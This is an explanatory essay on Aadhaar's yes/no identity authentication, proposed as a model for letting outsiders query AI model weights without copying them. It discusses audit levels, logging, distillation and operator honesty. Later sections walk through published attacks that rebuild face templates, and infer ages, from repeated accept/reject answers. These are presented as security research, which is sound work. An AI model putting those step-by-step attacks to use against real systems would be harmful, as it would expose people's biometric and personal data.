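# Aadhaar's Yes/No Authentication as a Model for Access to AI Model Weights

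## What it means to check a record without seeing it

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, is the largest digital identity system in the world according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), gives each person who enrols a twelve-digit number and stores their name, date of birth, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans in a central database. Licensed organisations such as banks can send UIDAI a person's number and some details to check whether they match the record. The basic service returns yes or no without showing the organisation the record.

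AI companies also have a record to protect, the weights of their models. Weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a model, and anyone with those numbers and suitable computers can run it. Governments, researchers and customers want to use these models or find out what they can do, but a company that gave each of them a copy would lose control of the weights. Aadhaar's design suggests a possible solution, in which one operator keeps the weights, gives outsiders answers instead of copies, and logs every request.

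### A shop, a customer and a date of birth

A shop that sells alcohol has to know whether a customer is over 18. Normally the customer shows an identity card, which also gives the shop assistant a name, a home address and an exact date of birth. Nothing technical stops the assistant from photographing the whole card. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) separates two problems here. The first is bundling, where the useful fact comes attached to others. The second is copying, where people who share information have no technical way to control how it is used afterwards. A customer can't solve the bundling problem by cutting out the date of birth and showing only that, because the shop needs the rest of the card to believe the date.

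The alternative is to ask someone who already holds the record. The shop asks whether the customer is over 18, is told "yes", and sells the bottle. Trask and colleagues give the similar example of bomb-sniffing dogs, which let a handler learn that a bag is safe without learning what its owner packed.

India has a working version of the age check. *New Aadhaar App dedicated to the nation* (Ministry of Electronics & IT, 2026) lists cinema bookings among the uses of a phone app that lets people share only the fields a check requires. At the app's launch in January 2026, the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said it could verify age without sharing any other personal data (India TV, *New Aadhaar app enables age verification on social media*, 2026). With the app, the customer's phone shares a digitally signed credential, whereas in Aadhaar authentication itself the organisation queries UIDAI's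 database.

Any such check has three roles. The *operator* holds the record and answers questions about it. The *verifier* asks the question and relies on the answer. The third role is the person or thing being checked, which in the shop example is the customer. For an AI model, the operator would be whoever holds the weights, usually the developer, and the verifier might be a safety institute, a business customer or a foreign government.

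The analogy with Aadhaar is weaker here because a model's weights are the model itself, whereas an Aadhaar record describes a person who exists apart from it. If the database has the wrong birthday, that person can dispute it with a birth certificate. A verifier who doubts an operator's answer about the weights would have little to compare it with, apart from whatever behaviour the operator lets outsiders observe.

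### One record or all of them

When the shop's customer says who they are, the operator compares that claim with one record. This is *authentication*. The *Aadhaar Act 2016* defines it as submitting an Aadhaar number along with demographic or biometric information to the central repository, which verifies whether the information is correct. In *identification*, somebody has a fingerprint or a photograph but no claimed identity, and searches every record to find out whose it is.

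The difference between authentication and identification matters for privacy. A shop that can only authenticate can confirm what a customer has told it, while one that can identify could photograph strangers through the window and learn their names. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) explains that Aadhaar's request format limits organisations to authentication, because every request must contain a single individual's twelve-digit number.

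Questions about AI models divide in much the same way. "Is the model you are selling today the one we tested in March?" concerns one record, and a yes or no would settle it. "Do you have any dangerous models?" requires a search through everything the company has, including things it may not have mentioned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed all the relevant systems and training runs. A yes/no service modelled on Aadhaar suits the first question but helps much less with the second, because an operator can truthfully answer every question about the models on its list and leave one off the list.

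### What weights are, and three kinds of access to them

When someone types a sentence into a chatbot, the software turns the words into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result into a score for each possible next word. Training, which sets the weights, is expensive, but the finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files that cost almost nothing to copy by comparison. Developers of *open-weight* models let anyone download these files, while developers of *closed* models keep the files and let people use the models through a controlled interface.

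"Access to a model" can therefore mean quite different things, and a lot of confusion comes from running them together.

Access to a model's weights can mean **holding a copy**. The holder can run the model without asking anyone, retrain it, remove its safeguards or pass it on. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes this as accidental exposure. Licence terms do little once copies are out of the developer's control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) draws that lesson from reports that people had used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence forbade.

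Access to a model can mean using it through a service. The user can only send inputs and read outputs, which specialists call *black-box access*. The operator can refuse a request, slow a user down, keep a log or close an account. Most people who have used a chatbot have had only this kind of access.

It can also mean **examining the model as an auditor**. An auditor may also have to work with black-box access, but many questions require looking inside the model. Hurel and colleagues describe a scale of access. At the bottom, the auditor sees only outputs and basic documentation. In the middle, the auditor may also see the probabilities the model gave to each possible word, or have permission to retrain it on their own data. At the top is *white-box access*, which covers the weights, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and the training data.

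At the top of that scale, an auditor who can read all the weights may be able to copy them. Developers respond by restricting access, which leaves evaluators with less than they need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't specify what that means in practice. A service that answered an auditor's questions without releasing the weights would ease this conflict, if the auditor could trust the answers.

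### What makes a check auditable

A check is *auditable* when each access leaves a record that someone other than the user can inspect. (An audit in the sense Brundage and colleagues use is a bigger thing, an examination of a whole company's systems, documents and conduct. Logs are one of the things such an auditor reads.)

Aadhaar does well on this point, at least on paper. The Act defines an "authentication record" as the time of the request, the identity of the requesting organisation and the response. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Aadhar and Security Issues* (2020), UIDAI's server creates an audit entry for each match and then sends back a digitally signed yes or no. People can view their own authentication history in the new app, so someone could in principle notice a check by a bank they had never visited.

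*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends having a dedicated team continuously monitor who can reach each part of the model infrastructure and how each person uses that access. Under this arrangement, the operator watches its own staff and writes the log itself. Such a log can reveal misconduct by a user, but it provides little evidence of misconduct by the operator unless an outsider can read it and has some reason to think it complete.

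### Has anyone proposed this?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for managing model weights the way UIDAI manages Aadhaar, so this comparison is an analogy drawn from related ideas. Indian policy discussion mostly takes a different approach. For example, a white paper that CADE describes in *India signals push to build AI on digital public infrastructure* treats digital identity and payments as "rails" on which developers can build AI applications. That would put AI on top of Aadhaar without settling who may access the weights.

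*Beyond the Binary* comes closest to Aadhaar's approach. It recommends controlled access modelled on biomedical archives such as dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards. It also recommends closed environments where researchers can work with a model without touching the raw weights. The archives mainly control who gets access. Aadhaar licenses the organisations that send queries and also limits what they can learn, which is the part worth trying with AI.

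Trask and colleagues use "structured transparency" for any arrangement that allows the wanted uses of information and blocks all others. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies this idea to AI. One benefit it lists is that small actors can audit information they cannot access. For example, a small country's regulator could audit a very large AI company.

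### Three demands on the operator

The design depends heavily on the operator, which has to control the only copy that matters, answer truthfully, and be accepted by both sides as having no stake in the answer.

Aadhaar depends less on holding the only copy of its data than an AI operator does on holding the only copy of its model's weights. Dates of birth also appear on passports and school certificates, and a thief who copied the whole Aadhaar database would do terrible damage to privacy but still couldn't issue a "yes" with UIDAI's signature on it, so shops would go on asking UIDAI. A thief who copies a model's weights has everything the service offered and never needs to ask the operator again. The operator can still control access to its own service, but people can get the same thing elsewhere.

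Someone can also imitate a model without stealing its files. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to *distil* OpenAI's models, that is, to train a new model on their outputs. Hurel and colleagues count this as model theft, although it doesn't involve taking the weights.

Keeping the files safe is hard. Training a large model takes many teams, so "one operator" in practice means many people with access. The Google DeepMind paper proposes giving each of them only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further by proposing to confine the weights to a few physical locations, under security that another party can verify. It also warns, drawing on work by Sella Nevo and colleagues, that protection against the most capable states could take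 many years to build.

**Truthful answers.** An operator can give misleading answers deliberately or by mistake. With an AI model, the easiest way to cheat is probably to let the auditor test a well-behaved version and sell customers a different one. The auditor then gets accurate answers about the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the model they examine is the one in use, but only from the second of their four audit levels upwards.

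UIDAI is about as disinterested as an operator can be about a customer's age. It gains nothing when a shop sells or refuses a bottle of wine, so both shop and customer can accept its answer. But this neutrality has limits. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* points out that UIDAI, as the single controlling body, could exclude individuals, companies or entire ethnic groups from using their Aadhaar identities.

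An AI developer is not in that position, because it sells the model and loses money if the answer to "is it safe?" is no. Having an independent body hold the weights, or at least inspect them and report, raises what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. The overseer becomes another well-informed party who could misuse what it knows, so somebody has to oversee the overseer. The overseer may also depend financially on the developer. Auditors in other industries commonly treat 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client as a threat to independence, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier companies to audit. Rival states have a harder version of the problem, since there may be no body that both would accept.

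### Learning little and being sure

Checking a record without seeing it raises two questions that are easy to confuse: how much the verifier learns about the record, and what assurance it has that the answer is true.

The customer with the scissors solved the privacy problem completely but left the verification problem unsolved. Trask and colleagues divide each problem in two. *Input privacy* concerns what leaks to whoever processes the information, and *output privacy* concerns what leaks to whoever reads the result. *Input verification* concerns whether the information came from a source the reader trusts, and *output verification* concerns whether it was processed correctly. They hold that privacy and verification are in tension, as in the shop, where the details that make a card convincing are the ones the customer would rather not share.

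The signature on Aadhaar's reply lets an organisation confirm that the "yes" came from UIDAI. It can't confirm that UIDAI's computers made the comparison properly, or that whoever enrolled the customer typed the right birthday. The organisation takes both on trust, which is reasonable for selling wine.

For AI models, more assurance has so far required more disclosure. On the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, an audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors have black-box access and limited inside information, and they take the company's statements largely at face value. An audit at the next level takes months, requires at least partial access to the model's internals, and costs perhaps $1 million or more. At the third level, auditors have white-box access to every model for several years.

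Even then, Brundage and colleagues think, a party who believed the company would take any chance to deceive would not rely on the result in a very high-stakes matter. Auditors who can read every weight may still wonder whether the monitoring equipment can be trusted. To satisfy a party that suspicious, Brundage and colleagues describe a fourth level, at which chips provide cryptographic evidence of what they are running and inspectors destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. In January 2026 they judged this fourth level infeasible, but thought it could be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

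## How Aadhaar answers yes or no

Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion live holders in March 2026 and had completed around 170 billion authentications since it began. The minister Jitin Prasada gave these figures to the upper house of India's parliament, according to Construction World's *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure*. More than 3,100 government benefit schemes use the system.

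UIDAI's *Aadhaar Authentication API Specification* (2019) is the manual for programmers who connect an organisation to the service. Version 2.5, from August 2019, still seems to be current, because the latest entries in UIDAI's *Authentication Documents* (2026), which runs to August 2026, are mostly circulars and checklists and include no new specification.

### From the fingerprint scanner to the database

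Suppose a woman goes to a ration shop to collect subsidised grain, and the shopkeeper has to check that she is the person on the list. She gives her Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a scanner. The scanner must be a *registered device*, meaning one on UIDAI's register of approved equipment. UIDAI rejects fingerprints from any other device.

Software on the device bundles the fingerprint with the time and any other details to be checked, and encrypts the bundle before it leaves the device. It generates a new key for each transaction, encrypts the bundle with that key, and then encrypts the key with UIDAI's public key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only UIDAI has the private key needed to decrypt, so nobody in the shop can read the fingerprint the shopkeeper passes along. The Aadhaar number is sent outside the encrypted bundle, so the organisation requesting the check sees it.

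The device also computes a *hash* of the bundle, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. UIDAI's server recomputes the hash when the bundle arrives and rejects the request if the two don't match.

The request then goes to the requesting agency, which holds a licence from UIDAI and is officially called an Authentication User Agency (AUA). For a ration shop, this might be the state's food department. The agency adds its licence key and digitally signs the request, and UIDAI's server checks that the signing certificate belongs to the right organisation. In April 2026 UIDAI still accepted signatures that used SHA-1, a hashing method that cryptographers no longer consider safe, though UIDAI's *Migration from SHA-1 to SHA-2 (SHA-256) for Digital Signing* (2026) announced plans to phase it out.

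The agency must send the request through an Authentication Service Agency, not over the open internet. The Authentication Service Agency has its own licence key and runs private lines into UIDAI's data centres. According to UIDAI's *Operational Model*, a requesting agency can also do this job itself. A shop with no signal may hold the encrypted request, but under the 2019 settings UIDAI rejects any request more than 24 hours old.

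The bundle goes to the Central Identities Data Repository (CIDR), Aadhaar's central database. The server decrypts the bundle, uses the number to find one record, compares the fingerprint with the one on file, writes an audit entry and signs its answer. The answer goes back along the same route, and the shop acts on it.

A "yes" from Aadhaar means that a person's fingerprint matched the record under the number they gave. The food department still has to check its own list to decide whether that person is entitled to grain. An AI operator's "yes" would have the same limit. It could confirm that a company is selling the model an auditor tested, but the auditor would still have to judge whether that model is safe.

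### Why she has to give her number

Because she gives her Aadhaar number, the CIDR has to compare her fingerprint with only one record instead of 1.34 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the matching software wrongly accepts one stranger in 100,000. A stranger who gave her number would then have a one in 100,000 chance of getting her grain, while a search of the whole database for any one fingerprint would wrongly match about 13,400 people.

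When someone enrols, UIDAI has to look beyond a single record to establish that the person doesn't already have a number. The restriction to one record therefore applies to the service that agencies get, not to UIDAI itself. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* makes the broader point that whoever runs a central identity database can always eavesdrop on the data or modify it.

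Matching fingerprints is inexact even against a single record, since two scans of a finger are never quite the same. UIDAI's *Data and Downloads* lists dust on the scanner, wet fingers and poor print quality as probable reasons for a failed match. Many people in India do manual labour, which wears fingerprints down. UIDAI's specification describes a separate procedure for finding which of a person's fingers scans best. So a "no" is fairly weak evidence that someone is an impostor. UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Regulations, 2021* require agencies to have a back-up way of identifying people, and forbid them to turn away anyone who can't or won't authenticate but can prove their identity by another suitable means.

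Checking a model would be easier in this respect, because a hash of the weights file could serve as the model's number and comparing two hashes gives an exact answer. But changing a single weight would change the hash, so the verifier couldn't tell from a "no" whether the company had made a trivial correction or swapped in another model.

### What the agency sends

Every request must include a consent flag, and UIDAI accepts only the value "Y". The agency sets the flag itself, so UIDAI has only the agency's word that the woman agreed. If the check uses her fingerprint or a one-time code sent to her phone, she has to take part. A check of her name and date of birth needs only details that the agency may already have on file, so the agency could run it without her. The 2021 regulations require the agency to get consent for that kind of check too, and to keep a record of that consent.

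The agency also gives each request a transaction number of up to 50 characters, which UIDAI copies into its reply so that the agency can match the reply to the request. When the check uses a one-time code, the agency must have requested the code with the same transaction number. This stops another application from intercepting the code and using it.

An agency can also send details to check, including a name, gender, date of birth or just the year, phone number, email address, postal address, fingerprints, iris scans or a face image. If it sends an age, the age matches when the person is at least that old. A licensed wine shop could send "18" to check that a customer is at least 18 without handling their date of birth.

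UIDAI can use an agency's licence to limit the kinds of detail it may send. UIDAI's specification has separate error codes for agencies that send personal details, addresses, fingerprints, irises or faces when their licence doesn't cover them. UIDAI thus controls which questions each verifier may ask as well as who may ask them, and an AI developer could license an auditor in much the same way.

### What comes back besides yes or no

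UIDAI's specification states that the service "only responds with a 'yes/no'". The 2021 regulations state more exactly that the reply contains yes or no "along with other technical details", of which there are many, but no identity information.

Some fields in the reply are administrative, such as the time, the transaction number and a unique code. A "no" also comes with an error code that gives the reason. Error 100 means that something in the personal details was wrong, 200 that the address was, and 300 that the fingerprint, iris or face didn't match. Other codes reveal that the holder has locked her fingerprints or her number against use, that the CIDR has no biometrics for her, or that UIDAI has suspended or cancelled the number. Error 998 covers numbers that don't exist.

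The reply also has a field called "info", with 24 flags that show whether particular details matched, including name, gender, date of birth, phone number, email, house, street and district. An agency that sends a correct name and gender with the wrong birth date can therefore see that the date was wrong, which matters more if it can keep guessing. The reply never gives the correct date.

In the best-finger procedure, the reply ranks the person's fingers from 1 to 10, leaving out any that can't be matched. The agency therefore learns something about the person's hands, though probably nothing it could easily misuse.

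UIDAI signs the whole reply, which also includes a hash of the personal details the agency submitted. The agency can later show an auditor or a court which details it asked about, when it asked, and what answer it got. UIDAI compares the signed reply to a paper signed by a gazetted officer, an official whose signature certifies documents in India. But the specification only recommends that agencies check the signature, and UIDAI says on its download page that they don't need the signing certificate if they won't be checking. An agency that skips the check relies on the private line and its operator for assurance that the "yes" came from UIDAI.

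### A different token for every agency

The "info" field also contains a *UID token*, a string of 72 characters that stands for the person. Suppose the woman from the ration shop uses a bank and a hospital that are both licensed. The bank gets the same token each time she authenticates, so it can recognise her, but the hospital gets a different one. If the two compared databases, they couldn't tell from the tokens that they had a customer in common, as they could if they both held her Aadhaar number.

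Even with tokens, the bank and the hospital could match her records by phone number, and UIDAI allows some agencies to store the Aadhaar number itself. UIDAI can also link the tokens, because it generates all of them.

She can also avoid giving out her Aadhaar number by using a *Virtual ID*, a random 16-digit number that UIDAI links to it and that she can replace when she likes. The CIDR can use either number to find her record. Agencies are not allowed to store Virtual IDs, and a stored one might no longer work, so they need the token as well. If she locks her Aadhaar number, requests that use it fail, but she can still use a Virtual ID.

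### e-KYC and offline verification

The yes/no check is one of two authentication services that UIDAI runs. The other, e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), returns the person's details. A person can also be verified offline by showing a document that UIDAI has signed, without anyone contacting the CIDR.

| | Yes/no check | e-KYC | Offline verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organisation gets | Yes or no, with technical details | Name, date of birth, gender, address and photograph | A signed document, or the parts the holder chooses to share |
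| Request to the CIDR | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entry in UIDAI's log | Yes | Yes | No |

A bank has to keep a file on each customer who opens an account, so it needs more than a "yes". Banks used to photocopy identity papers. With e-KYC, the customer authenticates by fingerprint or one-time code, and UIDAI sends the bank the details in the table. UIDAI's *Aadhaar e-KYC API Specification* (2019) divides agencies into "global" ones, which also get the full Aadhaar number, and "local" ones, which get only its last four digits. UIDAI normally encrypts the reply so that only the agency can read it, but an agency can, with UIDAI's approval, have the company that runs its private line decrypt it instead.

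Once UIDAI replies to an e-KYC request, the agency has a copy of the customer's data. The reply includes a date after which the agency may not use the data, and a customer who withdraws consent can have it deleted. UIDAI can enforce these rules with audits and penalties, but it can't delete a photograph from a bank's computers itself. UIDAI's *The Aadhaar (Authentication) Regulations, 2016* let an agency share e-KYC data with other organisations if the customer consented. The 2021 regulations also require UIDAI's specific permission and bar the recipient from sharing the data any further.

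e-KYC is therefore a poor model for weights, where handing out a copy defeats the purpose. Only the yes/no service avoids that, and even India's operator has had to offer something more generous alongside it.

In offline verification, the holder downloads a signed file or QR code, and the organisation checks the signature with UIDAI's published public key. The older formats contain the holder's name, address, gender, date of birth and photograph all together. In December 2025, UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025* (2025) added the Aadhaar Verifiable Credential, which holders can share in full or in part. The new phone app uses this kind of credential.

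Someone other than the holder could present a genuine document. Before the 2025 amendment, an organisation could check for this by comparing the person with the photograph in the QR code or by sending a code to the holder's registered phone. The photograph is often unclear, according to Mondaq's *Aadhaar Authentication and Offline Verification Amendment Rules*. The amendment added a face check that also works without the CIDR, comparing a live image with the photograph stored in the holder's Aadhaar app.

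Offline checks leave no central record of where people have shown their identity, so UIDAI doesn't find out that someone bought wine or checked into a hotel. But because these checks don't appear in a person's authentication history, the person can't use it to discover that somebody else has been presenting their document. The organisation doing the check may keep a log with the person's consent, but doesn't have to. A signed file can also go out of date, since it shows the address its owner had on the day UIDAI signed it.

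UIDAI still has some control over who uses these methods. Since December 2025, organisations have had to register before they can accept the credential through the app. UIDAI may also charge them for offline transactions, which presumably requires counting those transactions. An AI developer could likewise issue a signed certificate stating which tests a model had passed. A customer could check the signature without contacting the developer, but couldn't use the certificate to learn anything else about the model.

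### Who may ask

An organisation that wants to send requests has to apply to UIDAI, which can examine its documents and inspect its equipment before signing an agreement. The servers it uses to handle requests must be in India, and an outside auditor must examine its systems every year. UIDAI doesn't accept requests from organisations abroad without specific permission. With UIDAI's approval, a licensed agency can let another organisation make yes/no checks through it under a separate licence key. The agency is then jointly liable for what that organisation does. It can't share keys for e-KYC.

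Private companies also need a legal basis for requesting authentication, and the government widened that basis in January 2025. Under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance (Social Welfare, Innovation, Knowledge) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), any entity outside government may propose a use to the ministry responsible for its line of business. The use must serve one of the listed purposes and be "in the interest of State". If the ministry agrees, it recommends the proposal to the central government, which refers it to UIDAI. If UIDAI is also satisfied, an official notice follows.

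That is a lot of approvals, but the permitted purposes are broad. The amendment added "promoting ease of living of residents and enabling better access to services for them" as a purpose, which almost any consumer business could plausibly claim to serve. For example, the IT ministry approved the credit bureau TransUnion CIBIL's use of Aadhaar authentication in February 2026, according to Hello Banker's *Government Allows TransUnion CIBIL to Use Aadhaar for Identity Verification*.

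A licensed agency may use what it learns about a person only for the purpose it stated to them, and needs their consent to disclose it to anyone else. It may not store or share fingerprints or iris scans at all. It must notify the person of every authentication, successful or not, giving its name and the time. Such notices were optional under the 2016 regulations.

### Three sets of logs

The requesting agency, the company that runs the private line and UIDAI each keep a log. Under the 2021 regulations as first published, the agency keeps its log for two years, during which the person can ask to see it, and then archives it for at least another five. The agency may show the log to anyone else only to resolve a complaint or dispute, or on the order of a High Court judge. The line operator keeps its log for the same periods, but that log doesn't include the Aadhaar number or the person's details.

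UIDAI keeps by far the most complete log, because it stores the request itself, including the bundle with the fingerprint, along with the reply. It also keeps its log for the shortest time, since it must delete these records after six months unless a court or a pending dispute requires them. Someone who suspects that a bank has been checking up on them can compare the bank's log with UIDAI's during those six months. After that, they have to rely on records kept by the bank and its contractor.

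The regulations forbid UIDAI from storing the purpose of an authentication. Its log can show that the food department asked about someone on Tuesday morning and got a "yes", but the reason should appear only in the department's own files. This limits how much UIDAI can learn about people, though the agency's name will often reveal the purpose.

Leaving out the purpose also made the log less useful for catching misuse. Some government agencies ran several benefit schemes under one agency code, and UIDAI had trouble telling the schemes apart, which hindered audits and fraud detection. In January 2026, UIDAI therefore ordered government agencies to add up to five letters to the end of each transaction number to identify the scheme, such as "PMAY" for the housing programme Pradhan Mantri Awas Yojana (*Implementation of Unique Identifiers for Aadhaar-based Authentication Transactions*, 2026).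 UIDAI stores the transaction number with the rest of the request, so the log now comes very close to recording the purpose of those transactions, which it was meant to leave out.

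## What repeated yes/no answers reveal, and what they do not

A bank can work out a customer's age from UIDAI's yes/no answers. It asks whether she is at least 64 and, if the answer is no, whether she is at least 32. It keeps halving the range until, after seven answers, only one age is left. Each answer is only a yes or no, as the specification promises, but together they give the bank a fact that UIDAI's service is supposed to withhold.

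### How much one answer can carry

Information theory measures an answer by how far it narrows down the possibilities. The unit is the *bit*, the information in a yes/no answer when both outcomes were equally likely. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit on average, so k answers can tell apart at most 2^k records. Ten answers can separate 1,024 records. Thirty-one would be enough to single out one of Aadhaar's 1.34 billion holders if UIDAI answered questions about the whole database.

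Most answers carry much less than a bit, because the person asking can guess what is coming. If "yes" has probability p, the answer carries on average

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This comes to exactly 1 when p is one half. In a ration shop where 99% of customers get a "yes", it is only 0.08. Most of that comes from the rare "no", which carries 6.6 bits when it turns up, while the "yes" that everyone expected carries about 0.015.

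How much a yes/no answer reveals depends on the question. Someone born in the past 100 years has one of about 36,525 possible birth dates. If each question halved the remaining dates, sixteen questions would always be enough to find the right one, since 2^16 is 65,536. But answering no to "Were you born on 4 May 1985?" rules out only one date. The answer to the first such question gives about 0.0005 bits of information, and a guesser who tries one date at a time needs about 18,000 guesses on average.

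Aadhaar allows both kinds of question. UIDAI matches birth dates and years exactly but treats an age as a minimum. The bank could work out that a woman is 41 by asking whether she is at least 64 (no), 32 (yes), 48 (no), 40 (yes), 44 (no), 42 (no) and 41 (yes). Seven questions are enough to identify any age from 0 to 127, because seven yes/no answers have 2^7, or 128, possible combinations.

An agency that wants the exact birth date can combine these questions.

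| What the agency asks | Questions needed on average |
|---|---|
| Full dates, one after another | about 18,000 |
| The year, then dates within that year | about 230 |
| The age by halving, then the dates that fit it | about 190 |
| "Born before this date?" by halving (not offered by UIDAI) | about 15 |

Matching on the year alone cuts a guesser's work by a factor of almost 80, even though it looks like a privacy feature because the agency checks less than the full date. A harmless question can also reveal information when it is repeated. If a wine shop checks "at least 18?" on a customer's every visit, it will learn roughly when their birthday is once the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

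Aadhaar's replies also give more than one answer at a time, because their flags show which details matched. If two details have 100 possible values each, a guesser who gets a single yes or no for the pair might have to try all 10,000 combinations. With a separate flag for each detail, 100 requests are enough, because every request tests one value for each.

An AI operator would have to choose its questions with the same care. A wrong guess on an equality question, such as "Are you running the weights with this hash?", reveals almost nothing, because a typical hash has 2^256 possible values. But seven threshold questions like "Does the model score at least 70% on this test?", with different thresholds, reveal the score to the nearest percentage point.

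The weights are far too big to extract through yes/no answers. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights takes up eight trillion bits, so extracting it would take around eight trillion answers, or 250 years at a thousand answers a second. Limits on how much information may leave an AI audit are based on the same arithmetic. The arithmetic is much less reassuring about distillation, because the imitator wants the model's behaviour and doesn't need the exact weights.

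### Rebuilding a face from accepts and rejects

Repeated yes/no answers can leak fingerprint and face data as well as birthdays. Matching software turns each scan into a *template*, a list of numbers, and accepts a new scan if its numbers are close enough to the stored ones. *On the Leakage of Information in Biometric Authentication* (Pagnin, Dimitrakakis et al., 2014) proves that for several common ways of measuring closeness, the answers leak the template. An attacker who has one sample that matches can recover the whole template, and the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the template's length. Encrypting the stored template doesn't help, because the attacker needs only the yes/no answers.

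For example, a system might compare samples with a template of 1,000 zeros and ones and accept up to 100 wrong digits. The attacker takes an accepted sample and changes its digits one by one until the system first rejects it, which means the sample now has exactly 101 wrong digits. The attacker then flips each digit in turn, putting it back afterwards. The system accepts the sample again only if the flipped digit was wrong, so each answer shows whether that digit was right. This reveals all 1,000 digits in at most 2,000 attempts, although there are 2^1,000 possible templates.

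Modern face recognition uses templates made of decimal numbers. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) describes an attack on two widely used programs, ArcFace and FaceNet, whose templates each contain 512 numbers. The attack targeted 300 people from a standard collection of photographs. The paper assumes a system that keeps every template encrypted, even while comparing faces, so the attacker sees only whether each attempt succeeds.

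Geometrically, the templates the system accepts lie inside a ball centred on the stored template. The attacker starts by submitting other people's faces until the system wrongly accepts one, which takes 100 attempts on average if the system accepts 1% of strangers and 1,000 if it accepts 0.1%. The attacker then picks a random direction, steps outside the ball, and finds its edge by halving the search distance 20 times, using one attempt each time. Repeating this search gives 513 points on the edge. Because they are all equally far from the centre, the attacker can calculate the centre with ordinary algebra. The whole attack takes about 10,360 attempts at the 1% rate and 11,260 at the 0.1% rate.

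The recovered templates were almost exact. Rahimi and colleagues then generated a face image from each template, and at least 99% of these images passed the system the template came from. Between 34% and 80% also passed a different recognition program that held a different photograph of the same person, depending on the program and how strict it was.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a faster version of the attack in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026). They added a second collection of photographs and another measure of closeness, and got very close to the stored template for 97.6% to 100% of their targets. Using an AI model that generates faces, they cut the number of attempts from about 10,000 to about 2,000. Most lists of 512 numbers don't correspond to any human face, so an attacker who knows what faces look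 like has far fewer possibilities to tell apart.

They also measured how much an operator gains by replying only yes or no. Their best attack needed about 50 attempts against a system that returned a similarity score. Hiding the score made the attack about 40 times as long, which is useful but leaves the attack far from impossible.

These attackers had advantages that a ration dealer lacks. They could send the matcher any list of numbers and run the same template software themselves. Aadhaar accepts biometrics only from registered devices, which sign each scan, so an attacker would first have to compromise a device or feed it a long series of convincing fakes. The experiments also covered only faces, and none targeted Aadhaar. They do show that limiting each reply to yes or no does not guarantee safety when someone can ask many times.

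### Making questions expensive

Rahimi and colleagues suggest that operators limit the number of attempts, watch for sequences of attempts that get closer and closer to the acceptance threshold, and add some randomness to that threshold. UIDAI already limits attempts. Its server can block a device that sends requests too fast or gets too many errors, and it stops accepting guesses at a one-time code after a set number of tries. It also rejects exact repeats of earlier requests.

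A limit on attempts gives much more protection to information that takes many questions to extract than to information that takes only a few. If an operator allowed ten questions a day about each person, the 2,000-attempt face attack would take more than six months and the 10,000-attempt version nearly three years, but the bank would still learn its customer's age on the first day.

UIDAI's device blocks probably don't help with ages or birthdays. Only biometric requests carry the codes that identify a scanner, so when a request contains just a date, UIDAI has no scanner to block. The protection comes instead from the agency's licence and the request log. The agency signs each request, UIDAI stores it, and the rules require the agency to notify the customer every time. Seven age checks in a minute would look odd to an auditor, and even more so to the customer who received seven notices. These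 safeguards don't stop the agency from learning her age, but they make it easier to catch the agency if someone checks the log or the notices.

The reply could also contain less information. *Exploit the Leak* (2023), a study of biometric matchers, examines what happens when information about the distance calculation escapes along with the yes or no, for instance through malware or a *side channel* such as the time the computer takes. It treats even a small leak of this kind as something an attacker can use to rebuild the template. UIDAI deliberately gives out some extra information by using separate error codes for a wrong address and a failed fingerprint. A shopkeeper needs these codes to know whether to wipe the scanner or correct a form, but they are just as useful to an attacker who is guessing.

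Randomizing the answers would do more harm. If the server sometimes gives a wrong answer to confuse attackers, it will sometimes give one to a woman collecting her grain ration, and Aadhaar already turns away too many people like her.

### Who gets a "no"

Biometric matching makes two kinds of mistake. A *false accept* lets an impostor through, and a *false reject* turns away the right person. How likely a "no" is to indicate an impostor depends on both error rates and on the share of attempts made by impostors, a factor people tend to forget.

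Take some invented rates. One customer in 100 is an impostor, the matcher accepts 0.1% of impostors, and it rejects 2% of genuine customers. Out of 100,000 customers, the results would be:

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 genuine customers | 97,020 | 1,980 |
| 1,000 impostors | 1 | 999 |

A "yes" is very strong evidence of identity here, since only one in about 97,000 goes to an impostor. But a shopkeeper who treats every "no" as attempted fraud will be wrong about two-thirds of the time, because 1,980 of the 2,979 people who get one are who they say they are. This happens even though the matcher is correct in about 98% of all cases.

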